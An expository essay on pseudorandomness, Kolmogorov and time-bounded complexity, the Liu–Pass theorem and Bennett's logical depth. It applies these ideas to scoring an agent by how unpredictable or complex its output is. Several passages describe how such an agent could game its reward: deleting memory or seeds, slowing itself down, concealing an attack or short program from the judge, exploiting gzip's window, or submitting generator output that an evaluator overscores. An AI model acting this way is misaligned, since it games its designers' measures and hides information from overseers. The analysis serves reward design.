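A sealed audit stops an agent from choosing its own questions, but someone else then has to choose them. Cryptographers avoid the need for a list of questions by requiring a source of bits to be unpredictable to every observer with a realistic amount of computing time.

*Pseudorandom Generators*, a primer by the computer scientist Oded Goldreich, introduces the idea with a game in which Alice tosses a fair coin and Bob guesses how it will land. If Bob guesses before the toss, he is right half the time. If he guesses while the coin is in the air, its motion already determines the result, but he can't measure that motion precisely, so he does no better. Instruments that record the motion don't help if he can't do the calculation before the coin lands. With a fast enough computer as well, he might win far more often. The coin behaves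 the same way in every version, and only Bob's information and computing power change.

### The definition and the next-bit test

A pseudorandom generator G is a deterministic program that turns a seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits. Its running time must be at most polynomial in k, such as k² or k⁵. A distinguisher D is a program that reads an n-bit string and outputs 1 or 0. D may toss coins, and it must also run in polynomial time, but it can take much longer than the generator. If Uₖ and Uₙ are strings of k and n fair coin tosses, then

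advantage of D = |Pr[D(G(Uₖ)) = 1] − Pr[D(Uₙ) = 1]|

G is pseudorandom if, for every such D and every polynomial p, the advantage falls below 1/p(k) once k is large enough. Cryptographers call an advantage this small negligible.

The definition covers tests that nobody has thought of yet. Many ordinary random number generators have only passed a list of statistical tests, and Goldreich warns that this is little evidence of how they will do on the next one. A true pseudorandom generator can replace coin tosses in any efficient program. Finzi and colleagues use the example of quicksort, a sorting method that can make random choices. If it ran measurably slower with the generator's bits, anyone could tell those bits from coin tosses by timing it.

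The next-bit test, which Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali proposed in 1982, is closer to the everyday idea of unpredictability. An observer sees the first few bits of the output and guesses the next one. The generator passes if no efficient observer can do more than negligibly better than random guessing at any position. In the same year Andrew Yao proved that a generator passes this test exactly when it is pseudorandom.

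Half of the proof is easy. Suppose a predictor guesses some bit correctly with probability 1/2 + δ. A distinguisher can run this predictor and output 1 whenever the guess is right. The guess is right exactly half the time on coin tosses, so the distinguisher has an advantage of δ.

The other half uses what cryptographers call a hybrid argument, which Kalai (2025), in *Lecture 3*, sets out for students at MIT. Suppose D outputs 1 more often on the generator's output than on coin tosses, with an advantage of ε. Let Hᵢ be a string whose first i bits come from the generator and whose other bits are coin tosses, and let pᵢ be the probability that D outputs 1 on it. H₀ is then all coin tosses, Hₙ is the generator's full output, and

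ε = pₙ − p₀ = (p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (pₙ − pₙ₋₁)

This is the same telescoping sum as in the audit reward. Its n terms add up to ε, so at least one is ε/n or more.

Suppose that term is pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. A predictor for bit i takes the bits before it, appends a guess b chosen by coin toss, fills the remaining places with more coin tosses, and runs D on the result. If D outputs 1, the predictor answers b. Otherwise, it answers the opposite.

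When b is right, D sees an example of Hᵢ and outputs 1 with probability pᵢ. When b is wrong, D outputs 1 with probability 2pᵢ₋₁ − pᵢ, because the two cases are equally likely and have to average pᵢ₋₁. The final answer is correct if D outputs 1 in the first case or 0 in the second, so its probability of being correct is

½ pᵢ + ½ (1 − 2pᵢ₋₁ + pᵢ) = ½ + (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁)

An advantage of ε in telling n bits from random therefore gives a next-bit predictor with an advantage of at least ε/n.

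The repeating cycle 00010111 is an example. A random starting point in the cycle acts as a 3-bit seed, and reading eight bits from there stretches the seed to 8 bits. Let D output 1 only on the eight strings that can be produced this way.

| Bits taken from the cycle | Probability that D outputs 1 | Increase per added bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 1/32 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
| 5 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
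| 6 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 7 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1 | 1/2 |

The increases add up to D's advantage, 31/32. The predictor built from D always gets the eighth bit right, but it gets the fourth right only 17 times out of 32. A better predictor would always get the fourth bit right too, since three bits of the cycle determine the next.

Dividing by n can make the advantage much smaller. If D has an advantage of 1% on a million bits, the argument guarantees only a predictor that is right 50.000001% of the time. This loss doesn't matter in the asymptotic theory, because n is at most polynomial in k, so dividing by n can't make a noticeable advantage negligible.

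### A goal that covers every efficient observer

Under this standard, the goal "unpredictable to me" could be replaced with "unpredictable to every polynomial-time observer". The agent's score would then be the lowest average surprisal that any polynomial-time predictor could achieve, rather than the average surprisal under the agent's own predictor. The cryptographic literature does not discuss such goals, so this effect on an agent is an inference.

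In the 00010111 world, deleting one bit of memory raised the agent's old score over 1,000 steps from 3 bits to about 1,000. The new score stays at 3 bits or less, because a predictor with three bits of memory is still in the class of efficient observers, whether or not any machine is running it. For the same reason, the agent gains nothing by damaging an outside observer.

The new score is hard to compute, however, because nobody can run every efficient program. The best available evidence is a proof that any successful distinguisher would also solve some problem that researchers believe to be hard. If a judge relied instead on known attacks, an agent that discovered a new attack could protect its score by concealing it, and would then benefit from other people's ignorance rather than its own.

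### Single strings and finite lengths

The definition applies to a source of strings, not to a single string. For every string y, some efficient program has y built in and outputs 1 only when its input is y. Finzi and colleagues explain that early attempts to define a random sequence as one that passes every test failed because every sequence fails a test of this kind.

Averaging over seeds solves the problem, because a program with a billion outputs of a 128-bit generator built in would recognise a fresh output with probability about 3 × 10⁻³⁰.

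A judge therefore has to know how the agent made its string. Suppose one agent prints the same million digits every day, while another runs a generator on a fresh random seed and happens to print those digits once. Only the second agent meets the goal. An agent that uses no random seed never meets it, however complicated its program, because an observer can run the same program.

The definition is also asymptotic, so it guarantees nothing about seeds of any particular length. A secure generator changed to print only zeros for seeds shorter than a million bits would still satisfy it. A practical goal needs actual numbers. Stanford's *Pseudo-Random Number Generators* states the next-bit test for observers with running time t and advantage below ε. Even a perfect generator limits how small ε can be, because an observer can guess seeds. With a 128-bit seed, an observer that tries 2⁸⁰ seeds has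 about a 1 in 280 trillion chance of finding the right one.

The time limit t must not depend on the agent. If the goal is to produce output that no observer as fast as the agent can predict, the agent can gain by slowing itself down. For example, an agent that can try every 23-bit seed can soon predict the output of a generator with a seed that short, and so can every observer with the same time limit. If the agent cuts its own computing power far enough, the limit falls for all of them and the same output counts as unpredictable.

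### Do one-way functions exist?

Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. A function f is one-way if an efficient algorithm can compute f(x) from x, but no efficient algorithm, given f(x) for a random x, has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate, because nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from their product.

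A generator that doubles the length of its seed is a one-way function. If someone could recover seeds efficiently, they could test whether a string came from the generator by looking for its seed. They would often succeed on the generator's output but almost never on coin tosses, because at most one in 2ᵏ strings of 2k bits comes from a seed.

Building a generator from a one-way function is harder, since f(x) may hide x as a whole while revealing half of its bits. The construction needs a hard-core bit b(x), a single bit that is easy to compute from x but that no efficient algorithm can guess from f(x) noticeably better than at random. Every one-way function has a slightly modified version with such a bit, which records whether a random selection of the bits of x contains an odd number of ones. If f is also one-to-one and preserves length, Blum and Micali's generator starts from a seed s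 and outputs

b(s), b(f(s)), b(f(f(s))), …

This sequence passes the next-bit test when read backwards, because predicting the next bit would mean guessing b(x) from f(x). The reversed sequence is therefore pseudorandom by Yao's theorem. Reversing a string can't help an observer tell it from coin tosses, so the original sequence is pseudorandom too.

Other one-way functions need a more complicated construction. Under the construction known when Goldreich wrote in 2008, a k-bit seed was guaranteed only about as much security as the function provides on inputs of k^(1/8) bits. Matching the function's security on 128-bit inputs would have taken a seed of 128⁸ bits, or about 7 × 10¹⁶. Practical generators avoid such long seeds by relying directly on ciphers that have resisted attack.

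A proof that one-way functions exist would settle the most famous question in computer science, whether P equals NP. If P equaled NP, an efficient algorithm could find any solution that an efficient algorithm can check. Anyone can check a proposed input x by computing f(x), so an efficient algorithm could also find such an input, and no function would be one-way. Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026) that the question was still open and that there were no good approaches to it, so the existence of one-way functions also remained unproved.

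Researchers have been settling related questions quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Anthropic's paper proves that circuits of additions and multiplications that compute the permanent must grow faster than any polynomial. Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that this does not settle whether P ≠ NP, because such circuits could be much weaker than ordinary computers.

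Experts disagree about whether a proof of P ≠ NP is near. Fortnow does not expect to see one in his lifetime, from a person or a machine. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who feels for the first time that one "is not far". Even a proof might not be enough to show that one-way functions exist, because it would show that some problems are hard in the worst case, while a one-way function has to be hard to invert on typical inputs.

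An attack on one cipher could ruin a goal that relied on it, though it would not show that one-way functions don't exist. In a joint statement on 2 December, US security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptographic systems in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat to them (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A few days earlier, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that AI labs would soon release a major theoretical advance in code-breaking that would not endanger deployed systems. He treated reports of more dangerous results as rumours.

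A designer can avoid unproved assumptions by limiting the observers' memory instead of their time. Goldreich describes a generator that turns a seed of length proportional to m² into 2ᵐ bits that look random to every observer who has m bits of memory and reads the stream only once. Such an observer's advantage is at most 2⁻ᵐ, however long it computes between bits. The memory limit is essential because an observer with more memory than the length of the seed can recognise the generator's outputs.

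### What observers know about the seed

The phrase "every efficient observer" can't include observers who know the seed. A complete goal must specify what side information z the observers have, and compare (z, output) with (z, coin tosses). The choice of z determines whether an agent gains by forgetting the seed. The table gives the lowest average surprisal that an efficient observer can achieve on a million bits from a secure generator with a 128-bit seed. In each case the agent knew the seed at first.

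| What observers may see besides the earlier output | Agent keeps the seed | Agent deletes the seed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1,000,000 bits | About 1,000,000 bits |
| The agent's current memory | 0 bits | About 1,000,000 bits |
| Everything the agent has ever stored | 0 bits | 0 bits |

If the agent's current memory counts as side information, the agent can raise its score by a million bits by deleting 128 bits from memory. This is self-handicapping again, even though the goal now refers to every efficient observer. For a goal about surprise, a designer might reasonably include the agent's memory so that output the agent can predict doesn't count.

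Counting everything the agent has ever stored removes the reward for deletion, but it requires a log that the agent can't edit. The agent could still have a sealed device draw the seed and choose not to look at it, as it could with the encrypted stream.

If observers see only the output, deletion makes no difference to the score. The agent can then meet the goal while knowing exactly what it will do next, which is appropriate if the aim is to keep secrets from others. Two agents with the same seed could also predict each other perfectly while looking random to everyone else. Goldreich describes a tool for this, the pseudorandom function, which lets people who share a short seed agree on a random-looking response to any situation without communicating.

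Deleting old secrets is also good cryptographic practice. In a version of Blum and Micali's generator from Stanford lecture notes, each step turns the current state into a new state and one output bit. A thief who copies the current state can compute every later bit. But if the machine has erased its earlier states, a similar hybrid argument shows that the earlier bits still look random to the thief. A rule against all forgetting would prevent cheating, but it would also ban this protection.

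### When a short seed is enough

Generators make this kind of unpredictability very cheap, since one short seed yields as many bits as anyone is likely to want.

This property is useful for a lottery. An efficient betting system that noticeably beat the odds could also be used to tell the generator's output from coin tosses, so no such system exists. The organisers still have to pick the seed fairly and keep it secret from everyone, including their own staff, until the last draw that depends on it.

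A generator also works well in games where a player has to be unpredictable. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Game theorists recommend a mixed strategy of showing each side with probability 1/2. If a player uses a generator instead, an opponent who won noticeably more than half the rounds would be a successful next-bit predictor, which the generator's security rules out. The player can know its own next move, because only the opponent has to be unable to predict it.

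This goal doesn't suit an agent that is supposed to look for new patterns. Running a pseudorandom generator takes little computation, so the agent could run one forever and never look at the world. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output contains almost no structure an efficient observer could learn. The goal would also give the agent little or no credit for studying anything with a simple pattern, because some efficient observer can already predict it.

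The class of efficient observers includes every fast program, even those nobody has written yet. Long before Newton was born, it included a program with the law of gravity built in, though nobody knew the law. A goal that assumes observers already use every efficient method therefore can't reward anyone for discovering one.

### Eagle's account and its critics

The philosopher Eagle (2005) argues in *Randomness is Unpredictability* that randomness is a special case of unpredictability, so it depends on what someone can know. On his account, an event is random for a predictor with a given theory if the available evidence doesn't change the probability that the theory alone gives the event. A fair coin qualifies because knowing the earlier tosses leaves the probability of heads at 1/2. A coin known to land heads 99% of the time also qualifies because, although the next toss is easy to guess,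 knowing the earlier ones doesn't improve the guess.

A generator's output also fits Eagle's account well, because it can be random for an observer without the seed and not for one who has it. But Eagle's definition is relative to one predictor and one theory, while the cryptographic definition covers a whole class of observers.

One objection is that randomness concerns physical chance, regardless of what anyone can predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* discusses a "Commonplace Thesis" that something is random if and only if it happens by chance. Once someone has fixed the seed, a generator's output involves no chance, yet most observers still can't predict it. Outcomes determined by chance can also be predictable. Suppose a machine records the clicks of a Geiger counter and plays them back a day later. A listener who heard the original clicks can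 predict the whole playback, although chance determined every click. Eagle could reply that the original clicks were random for this listener and the playback is not.

In a later handbook chapter, *Probability and Randomness*, Eagle writes that there is "little systematic to say about randomness and credence", or degree of belief. A rational person can be certain of a random outcome, as anyone who has checked yesterday's lottery numbers is, even though the draw was random. The 2005 account can handle this case if it considers only forecasts made before the event.

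A harder objection is that this account makes the world more random for a worse predictor. The 00010111 cycle is random for a predictor that remembers only the last two bits, since the next bit is then equally likely to be 0 or 1. Most people would probably say that the cycle isn't random and that this predictor is just bad at predicting it. A defender of the account could consider only predictors that meet some standard of competence, much as cryptographers consider all efficient ones. Or the defender could accept that the cycle really is random for that predictor. That may be accurate, but a goal based on this kind of randomness would reward an agent for making itself a worse predictor.

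Goldreich accepts that randomness is relative in this way. He calls his approach behaviouristic because it treats two sources as equivalent if no efficient observer can tell them apart. He contrasts it with definitions based on program length, which concern the simplest explanation of a string rather than how the string appears to an observer.

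## Kolmogorov complexity with and without a time limit

Under definitions based on program length, a string x is random if K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints it, is close to the length of x. An n-bit string x is c-random if K(x) > n − c. Finzi and colleagues explain that a string of fair coin tosses fails this condition with probability below 2⁻ᶜ, so the gap n − K(x) can serve as a statistical test. For example, if someone found a 999,900-bit program that printed a particular million-bit string, they could be almost certain that the string did not come from a fair coin, because a fair coin produces such a compressible string with probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

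### Martin-Löf's tests

In 1966 the mathematician Per Martin-Löf defined an infinite sequence as random if it passes every test that a program can carry out. Without the restriction to programs, no sequence would be random, because each one fails the test that rejects only that sequence. Each test has levels, and level m may reject at most a share 2⁻ᵐ of all sequences. A sequence fails the test if every level rejects it. For example, one test rejects sequences with a 0 in every even position. Its level m rejects a sequence if the first m even positions all contain 0, which has probability 2⁻ᵐ for fair coin tosses.

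A program can test for one particular sequence only by computing it, so every computable sequence, including the binary digits of π/4, fails some test. Most sequences are not computable, so no program can single them out in this way.

Martin-Löf's definition is equivalent to incompressibility. A sequence is random exactly when there is a constant c such that K(first n bits) ≥ n − c for every n, where K counts only programs that mark their own end. The first million digits of π/4 fall far short of this bound, because a program that prints them needs only a method for computing π and the number one million. The definition is also equivalent to one based on gambling, which calls a sequence random if no betting strategy of a suitable kind can win unlimited money on it.

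### Complexity has to come from outside

An agent scored by K(x) can raise its score by tossing coins, since a million tosses add about a million bits, but it has no reason to handicap itself.

The agent can't earn this score by computation alone. Suppose its program and initial memory take up p bits and it runs without any input. Anyone could reproduce its output after T steps by using a copy of the agent and the number T, so

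K(output) ≤ p + K(T) + a constant

A year of computing at a billion billion steps per second would add only about 100 bits through K(T), the complexity of the step count. John von Neumann made a related point in 1951, when he said that arithmetic cannot produce truly random digits. To produce much more complexity than its own code contains, an agent needs an outside source such as coin flips or radioactive decay.

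The same bound applies to mathematical proofs. A program can list every proof from a fixed set of axioms, shortest first, and stop at the first proof of a given theorem. That proof is hardly more complex than the statement of the theorem, even if it fills thousands of pages. An agent that maximised K(x) would therefore score higher by recording coin tosses than by looking for proofs.

### Chaitin's limit

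A similar program shows why no formal system can prove that a string is very complex. The program searches all the proofs in a system until it finds one that K(x) > 5,100 for some string x, and then prints x. Suppose the axioms and the search procedure take 5,000 bits and the number 5,100 takes another 25, so the program is 5,025 bits long. If it found such a proof, it would print x, so K(x) would be at most 5,025. The system could also prove this from the program's steps, and would then have proved two contradictory statements. A consistent system therefore contains no such proof for any string.

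An agent rewarded only for complexity it could prove would be limited to about 5,100 bits, however long its strings were. Adding axioms would raise this limit by little more than the length of the new axioms.

Knowing how a string was made gives better evidence of its randomness than a proof does. Someone who watches a million coin tosses can be more than 99.9% sure that the resulting string is 10-random, but this evidence isn't available to someone who receives only the string.

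### Adding a time limit

Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Levin complexity, Kt(x), adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the program's length instead of setting a fixed time limit.

Suppose three strings each have 2²⁰ bits (1,048,576). The first repeats 01, and a 200-bit program can print it. The second comes from a pseudorandom generator with 5,000 bits of code and a 128-bit seed. The generator takes 64 steps to produce each bit, or 2²⁶ steps in total. The third comes from coin tosses. A program can also print any of the three by storing the whole string, plus 100 bits of code to copy it out. The repeating and copying programs take one step per bit. The table gives the length of the shortest of these programs in each case, and the true complexities could be somewhat lower.

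| String | K^t, t = 2 million | K^t, t = 1 billion | Kt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 repeated | 200 | 200 | 220 |
| Generator's output | 1,048,676 | 5,128 | 5,154 |
| Coin tosses | 1,048,676 | 1,048,676 | 1,048,696 |

Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe K^t as a curve that never rises as the time limit grows. It starts near the string's length, because the fastest program returns a stored copy, and eventually reaches K(x). For the generator's output, the curve drops by the time the limit reaches 2²⁶ (about 67 million) steps. For coin tosses, it almost never drops by more than a few bits.

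The time limit therefore has to cover the generator's running time. *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (2026) relies on functions that take T steps to compute. When t is far below T, their outputs have high K^t even for programs that are given the input. An agent could use such a slow function to get a high score under a fixed limit. This trick is nearly worthless under Kt, because making the generator a thousand times slower adds only about 10 bits to Kt.

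### Short programs that nobody can find

The encryption device from the section on compression progress earns almost nothing if the score uses K^t. K^t is the minimum length over all programs that produce the data within the time limit, including one that already contains the right key, so revealing the key barely changes K^t. A real compressor has to find its program, so it stores the whole stream uncompressed until it has the key.

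Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this for infinite sequences in *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension*. They compare how far fast programs can compress a sequence with how well a fast gambler can bet on it. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each bit in turn. The payoffs depend on a parameter s between 0 and 1. Staking everything on the correct bit multiplies the money by 2ˢ, and splitting the stake equally multiplies it by 2ˢ⁻¹. When s is 1, the game is fair. When s is 0.5, a gambler who splits every bet loses about 29% of their money each round, so they must predict well to profit.

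A sequence's polynomial-time dimension is the lowest s above which some polynomial-time strategy can win unlimited money. It is 0 for a repeating sequence and almost always 1 for coin tosses. Without time limits, the dimension equals the rate at which programs can compress the sequence. The two are also equal when programs and gamblers are both limited to polynomial memory. But if one-way functions exist, some sequences have a dimension close to 1 even though a fast program, only a tiny fraction of the prefix's length, can print each prefix. Every fast gambler does about as badly on these sequences as on coin tosses.

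Hitchcock and Vinodchandran had asked years earlier whether the two polynomial-time measures always agree. Nandakumar and colleagues showed that, if one-way functions exist, they do not.

### What it takes to compute K^t

Unlike K(x), K^t(x) is computable, because a program can run every shorter program for t steps. Chaitin's limit doesn't apply to K^t(x), since the completed search proves its value. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) likewise distinguishes computing K^t from certifying randomness without a time limit. But for a typical 1,000-bit string, the search would have to test roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs.

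Researchers in the Soviet Union asked in the 1960s whether an algorithm could avoid this search for a large share of strings. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) connected the question to cryptography. Liu and Pass call K^t mildly hard on average if, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm, including randomized ones, gets K^t wrong on at least 1/p(n) of all n-bit strings once n is large enough. They proved that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard on average. This holds for every polynomial time limit t(n) of at least (1 + ε)n, for any constant ε > 0.

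#### From hardness to one-way functions

Let c be a constant such that every n-bit string has a program of at most n + c bits. Liu and Pass define a function f whose input is a number ℓ followed by n + c bits. The function runs the first ℓ of those bits as a program for t steps, then outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed.

Computing f is easy. Inverting it on the output (ℓ, z) means finding an ℓ-bit program that prints z within the time limit. An algorithm that could always do this could also compute K^t(z) by trying ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the inversion first succeeded.

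The argument needs more care if the inverter occasionally fails, because random programs don't print all strings equally often. Suppose n is 1,000 and c is 10. The function picks the right ℓ for a given string z with probability 1/1,024, and then picks a shortest program for z with probability at least 2⁻¹⁰¹⁰. So z appears with the correct ℓ at least about a millionth as often as z would appear in coin tosses. If the method gave the wrong K^t for 1% of strings, the inverter would fail at least about once in 100 million attempts.

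If K^t is mildly hard, every efficient inverter must therefore fail noticeably often. This makes f only weakly one-way, since an inverter might still succeed most of the time. Andrew Yao showed how to turn any weakly one-way function into a fully one-way function.

#### From one-way functions to hardness

The other direction starts from an earlier result by Kabanets and Cai and by Allender and colleagues. One-way functions can be used to build pseudorandom generators, whose outputs have low K^t when t is large enough, while strings of coin tosses almost always have high K^t. An efficient algorithm that computed K^t for every string could therefore distinguish the generator's outputs from coin tosses, which would break the generator.

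This argument fails for an algorithm that is allowed a few errors. A generator with a 128-bit seed has at most 2¹²⁸ outputs among the 2¹,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ strings of a million bits, so an algorithm could be wrong about all of them and still be right about nearly every string.

Liu and Pass avoid this problem with a generator that stretches its seed only slightly and loses very little of the seed's entropy. If a generator adds 20 bits and never produces the same output from two seeds, its outputs make up about one in a million strings of their length. An algorithm that is wrong about only one string in a billion must be correct on roughly 99.9% of these outputs, so it can still break the generator. Liu and Pass did not know how to build such a generator from every one-way function, so they used one that works only for a certain part of its seeds, which was enough for their proof.

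The proof also covers approximate answers. For strings of 1,000 bits, an algorithm that always answers "1,000" is within about 20 bits of K^t on all but roughly one in a million strings. Liu and Pass show that if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can do much better than this trivial method.

### Later results

The original theorem concerns strings chosen uniformly at random, but an agent's strings usually come from some other process. Ilango, Ren and Santhanam extended the equivalence to strings from any source that an efficient program can sample. *Quantum Meta-Complexity Is All You Need* (2026) describes their result and presents a quantum counterpart, which links a quantum version of K^t to one-way puzzles. A quantum computer can generate a one-way puzzle together with its solution, but cannot solve it given only the puzzle. Such puzzles might exist even if one-way functions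 don't.

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys what researchers knew by October 2026. The problem of deciding whether K^t(x) is at most some number s is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions an efficient algorithm can check. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can solve this problem for every string. Nobody knows whether it is among the hardest problems in NP, or whether an efficient way to estimate K^t would make all NP problems easy on typical inputs.

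Some problems solvable in exponential time are known to have no polynomial-time algorithm. Computing Levin complexity, Kt, seems likely to be one of them, but nobody has proved it. In 2019 Igor Oliveira proved the corresponding result for rKt, a randomised version in which the program may toss coins and must print x with probability at least 2/3. No randomised polynomial-time algorithm can compute rKt correctly for every string, whether or not one-way functions exist.

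Oliveira's proof assumes that such an algorithm exists and derives a contradiction. The algorithm could recognise compressible strings, and other researchers had shown how to turn this into an efficient method for learning any small circuit. Such a method implies that some problem solvable in randomised exponential time has no small circuits. But small circuits can reduce every problem solvable in randomised exponential time to computing rKt, so the assumed algorithm would mean that all of these problems have small circuits.

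### Scoring an agent by K^t

Liu and Pass do not discuss rewards, so what follows is an inference. Suppose an agent earns K^t(x) for each string x it prints, with the time limit t set to a billion steps. Damaging its own predictor doesn't raise the reward, and running the generator in the table earns only 5,128 bits. To earn a million bits, the agent has to find a real source of randomness or run a function that takes far more than a billion steps.

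This holds only if someone can compute the score. By the definition of pseudorandomness, an efficient evaluator must give the generator's outputs nearly the same distribution of scores as coin-toss strings. If it correctly scores 99% of coin-toss strings above a million bits, it also scores about 99% of the generator's outputs above a million. The agent could therefore run the generator and receive about 200 times the true score.

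A better evaluator would not solve the problem, because any efficient method that reliably identified the generator's outputs would break the generator. If one-way functions exist, no feasible evaluator can reliably compute a measure that gives every generator's output a low score. High accuracy on random strings also offers little protection, because the agent chooses which strings to submit. Even the evaluator that always answers "1,000" is nearly perfect on coin tosses.

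The evaluator's task is easier when the agent is rewarded for a lower K^t, because the agent can hand over a short program and the evaluator can run it to check that it prints x in time. An agent rewarded for a higher K^t would want to hide any short program it knew. A designer could offer other people a prize for finding one, but this would only catch generators that someone knows how to break.

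### Practical compressors as predictors

A designer could replace K^t with the size of a compressed file, which in effect makes the compressor the reference predictor. Goldberg and colleagues explain that a model that gives a text probability P can be used to encode it in about −log₂ P bits, its surprisal. Compressed sizes can also be converted back into relative probabilities. If a compressor needs three extra bits to store one possible continuation and five to store another, it in effect assigns the first four times the probability of the second. Delétang and colleagues have used language models to compress text, images and audio, and ordinary compressors such as gzip to generate data.

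These predictors have limits that an agent can exploit. The program gzip looks for repeated material only within the previous 32,768 bytes. An agent could toss coins to make a block of 40,000 bytes and then print it 100 times. The compressed file would take up about four million bytes, although a short program and one copy of the block could reproduce it. If the agent could also shorten gzip's memory, it could get a high score with a smaller block. Shortening the memory is the same trick as deleting a bit of memory in the 00010111 world.

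In *The Value of a Prompt*, Pass (2026) deliberately builds a measure of this kind to quantify how much a hint contributes to something a language model produces, such as a proof. He replaces the universal computer in the definition of Levin complexity with the language model. The complexity of a text is then its surprisal under the model plus the logarithm of the compute used for any thinking the model does first. Pass takes the median over many samples of that thinking, so a rare lucky idea has little effect.

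The value of a prompt is the amount by which it lowers this complexity. A hint that makes a proof a thousand times as likely, or reduces the computation used for thinking to a thousandth, is worth about 10 bits. Unlike K^t, this quantity is practical to estimate, because the model outputs the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). Pass also shows that if a prompt is worth b bits, reproducing the text without it typically takes 2ᵇ times as much computation.

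Random text scores highly here too. In Pass's example, a model finds a proof without help, and someone adds a meaningless random string to the end. A prompt that supplies the string then gets credit for nearly all of the string's length, though it contributed nothing to the proof. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 1,000 random tokens would add about 16,600 bits to the prompt's score. Pass argues that the measure works as intended and that users have to specify what they value. Where a program can check the proof, he suggests scoring the result of that check instead of the text.

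The generator in the table shows how far this measure can differ from K^t. Suppose the text is the generator's output, the prompt is the 128-bit seed, and the model can run the generator's steps while reasoning. Without the seed, the model can do no better than guess each bit, so the output's complexity is about a million bits. The seed reduces this to little more than the logarithm of the amount of computation used in reasoning. By Pass's measure, the seed therefore lowers the output's complexity by about a million bits, whereas putting it in the prompt shortens the table's program for the output by only 128 bits.

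## Logical depth: rewarding the work behind an object

Random text gets close to the maximum score on measures based on program length, so an agent can score highly by tossing coins. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed measuring the computation behind an object instead of the length of its description, and called this its logical depth. For example, a table showing who wins each of a million hard chess positions with perfect play is probably deep, because a short program containing the rules could compute it, but only through a very long search.

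Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, treats the programs that print a string as competing explanations of where the string came from. The shortest program is the most plausible explanation, and a program that can be shortened by s bits contains s bits of ad hoc assumptions. A program that stores the finished chess table contains a huge number of these bits, because every answer in the table is an assumption.

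A string x is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints x in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits. The number d measures the work, and s measures how strong the evidence is that the work took place.

Without s, depth would be the running time of the shortest program, and a slight change of programming language could alter it enormously. Suppose a string's shortest program has 1,000 bits and runs for 2⁶⁰ steps, while a 1,001-bit program prints the same string in a million steps. The string's depth would be 2⁶⁰ steps. In a slightly different language the faster program might be the shorter one, and the depth would fall to a million. With s set to 20 bits, the depth is at most about a million steps in both languages, because the faster program is no more than a bit or so longer than the shortest one.

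### Why repetition, noise and generator output are shallow

The previous section compared three strings of 2²⁰ bits: 01 repeated, coin tosses, and the output of a pseudorandom generator. All three are shallow at a significance of 1,000 bits. A 200-bit program prints the repeating string in about a million steps, and it is too short to be compressed by 1,000 bits. A program that stores the whole string prints the coin tosses just as fast, and it almost certainly can't be compressed by 1,000 bits.

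A program that stores the generator's output is over a million bits longer than necessary, so it doesn't count as a plausible explanation. But the generator and its seed form a plausible program of 5,128 bits that finishes in 2²⁶ (about 67 million) steps, so the output's logical depth is at most that modest number of steps.

Depth barely changes when someone copies an object or pads it with zeros or random digits. Noise damages the evidence of the work behind the object and so reduces its significance. Bennett imagines replaying the Earth's history with pseudorandom choices in place of every accident. The resulting plants and animals would have very low Kolmogorov complexity, but about the same depth as real ones.

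### The slow growth law

Bennett uses a flask of sterile nutrient to illustrate how depth grows. If someone adds a single bacterium, the flask soon fills with bacteria. The second law of thermodynamics would also allow bacteria to fill the flask without the first one, but this essentially never happens. Almost all the depth comes from the first bacterium, which contains evidence of billions of years of evolution, and its descendants add little.

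Under the slow growth law, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast process that uses chance can do so only with low probability.

To see why, suppose a program p prints x within d steps and is not compressible by s bits. A process with a q-bit program then turns x into y in t steps. Running the two programs in sequence prints y in about d + t steps. Given a short description of the combined program, one can recover p by removing the first q bits. If the combined program were compressible by slightly more than s + q bits, p would be compressible by s bits, contradicting the assumption. So y cannot be deeper than about d + t steps at a significance slightly above s + q.

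For example, if x is no deeper than a million steps at 50 bits of significance, a 200-bit process that runs for 1,000 steps cannot make it deeper than about 1,001,000 steps at a little over 250 bits. Coin tosses could produce the finished chess table by luck, but they rarely help, because each further bit of significance halves the probability.

Depth can also fall. Bennett describes a row of cells that update by a fixed, reversible rule. Starting from a simple pattern, the row becomes deeper as it records more of its own past. After an extremely long run, however, writing down the number of steps takes about as many bits as writing down the state of the row. An explanation that simulates the history is then no simpler than one that stores the state, so the row is shallow again. Bennett suggests that the Sun never organised itself as the Earth did because its turbulent gas quickly destroys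 traces of past events, such as the positions of old sunspots.

Two shallow objects can also be deep together. If someone encrypts the chess table by flipping its bits according to a list of coin tosses, the encrypted table looks like coin tosses too. The list and the encrypted table are each shallow, but anyone who has both can quickly recover the deep table.

### Computational depth

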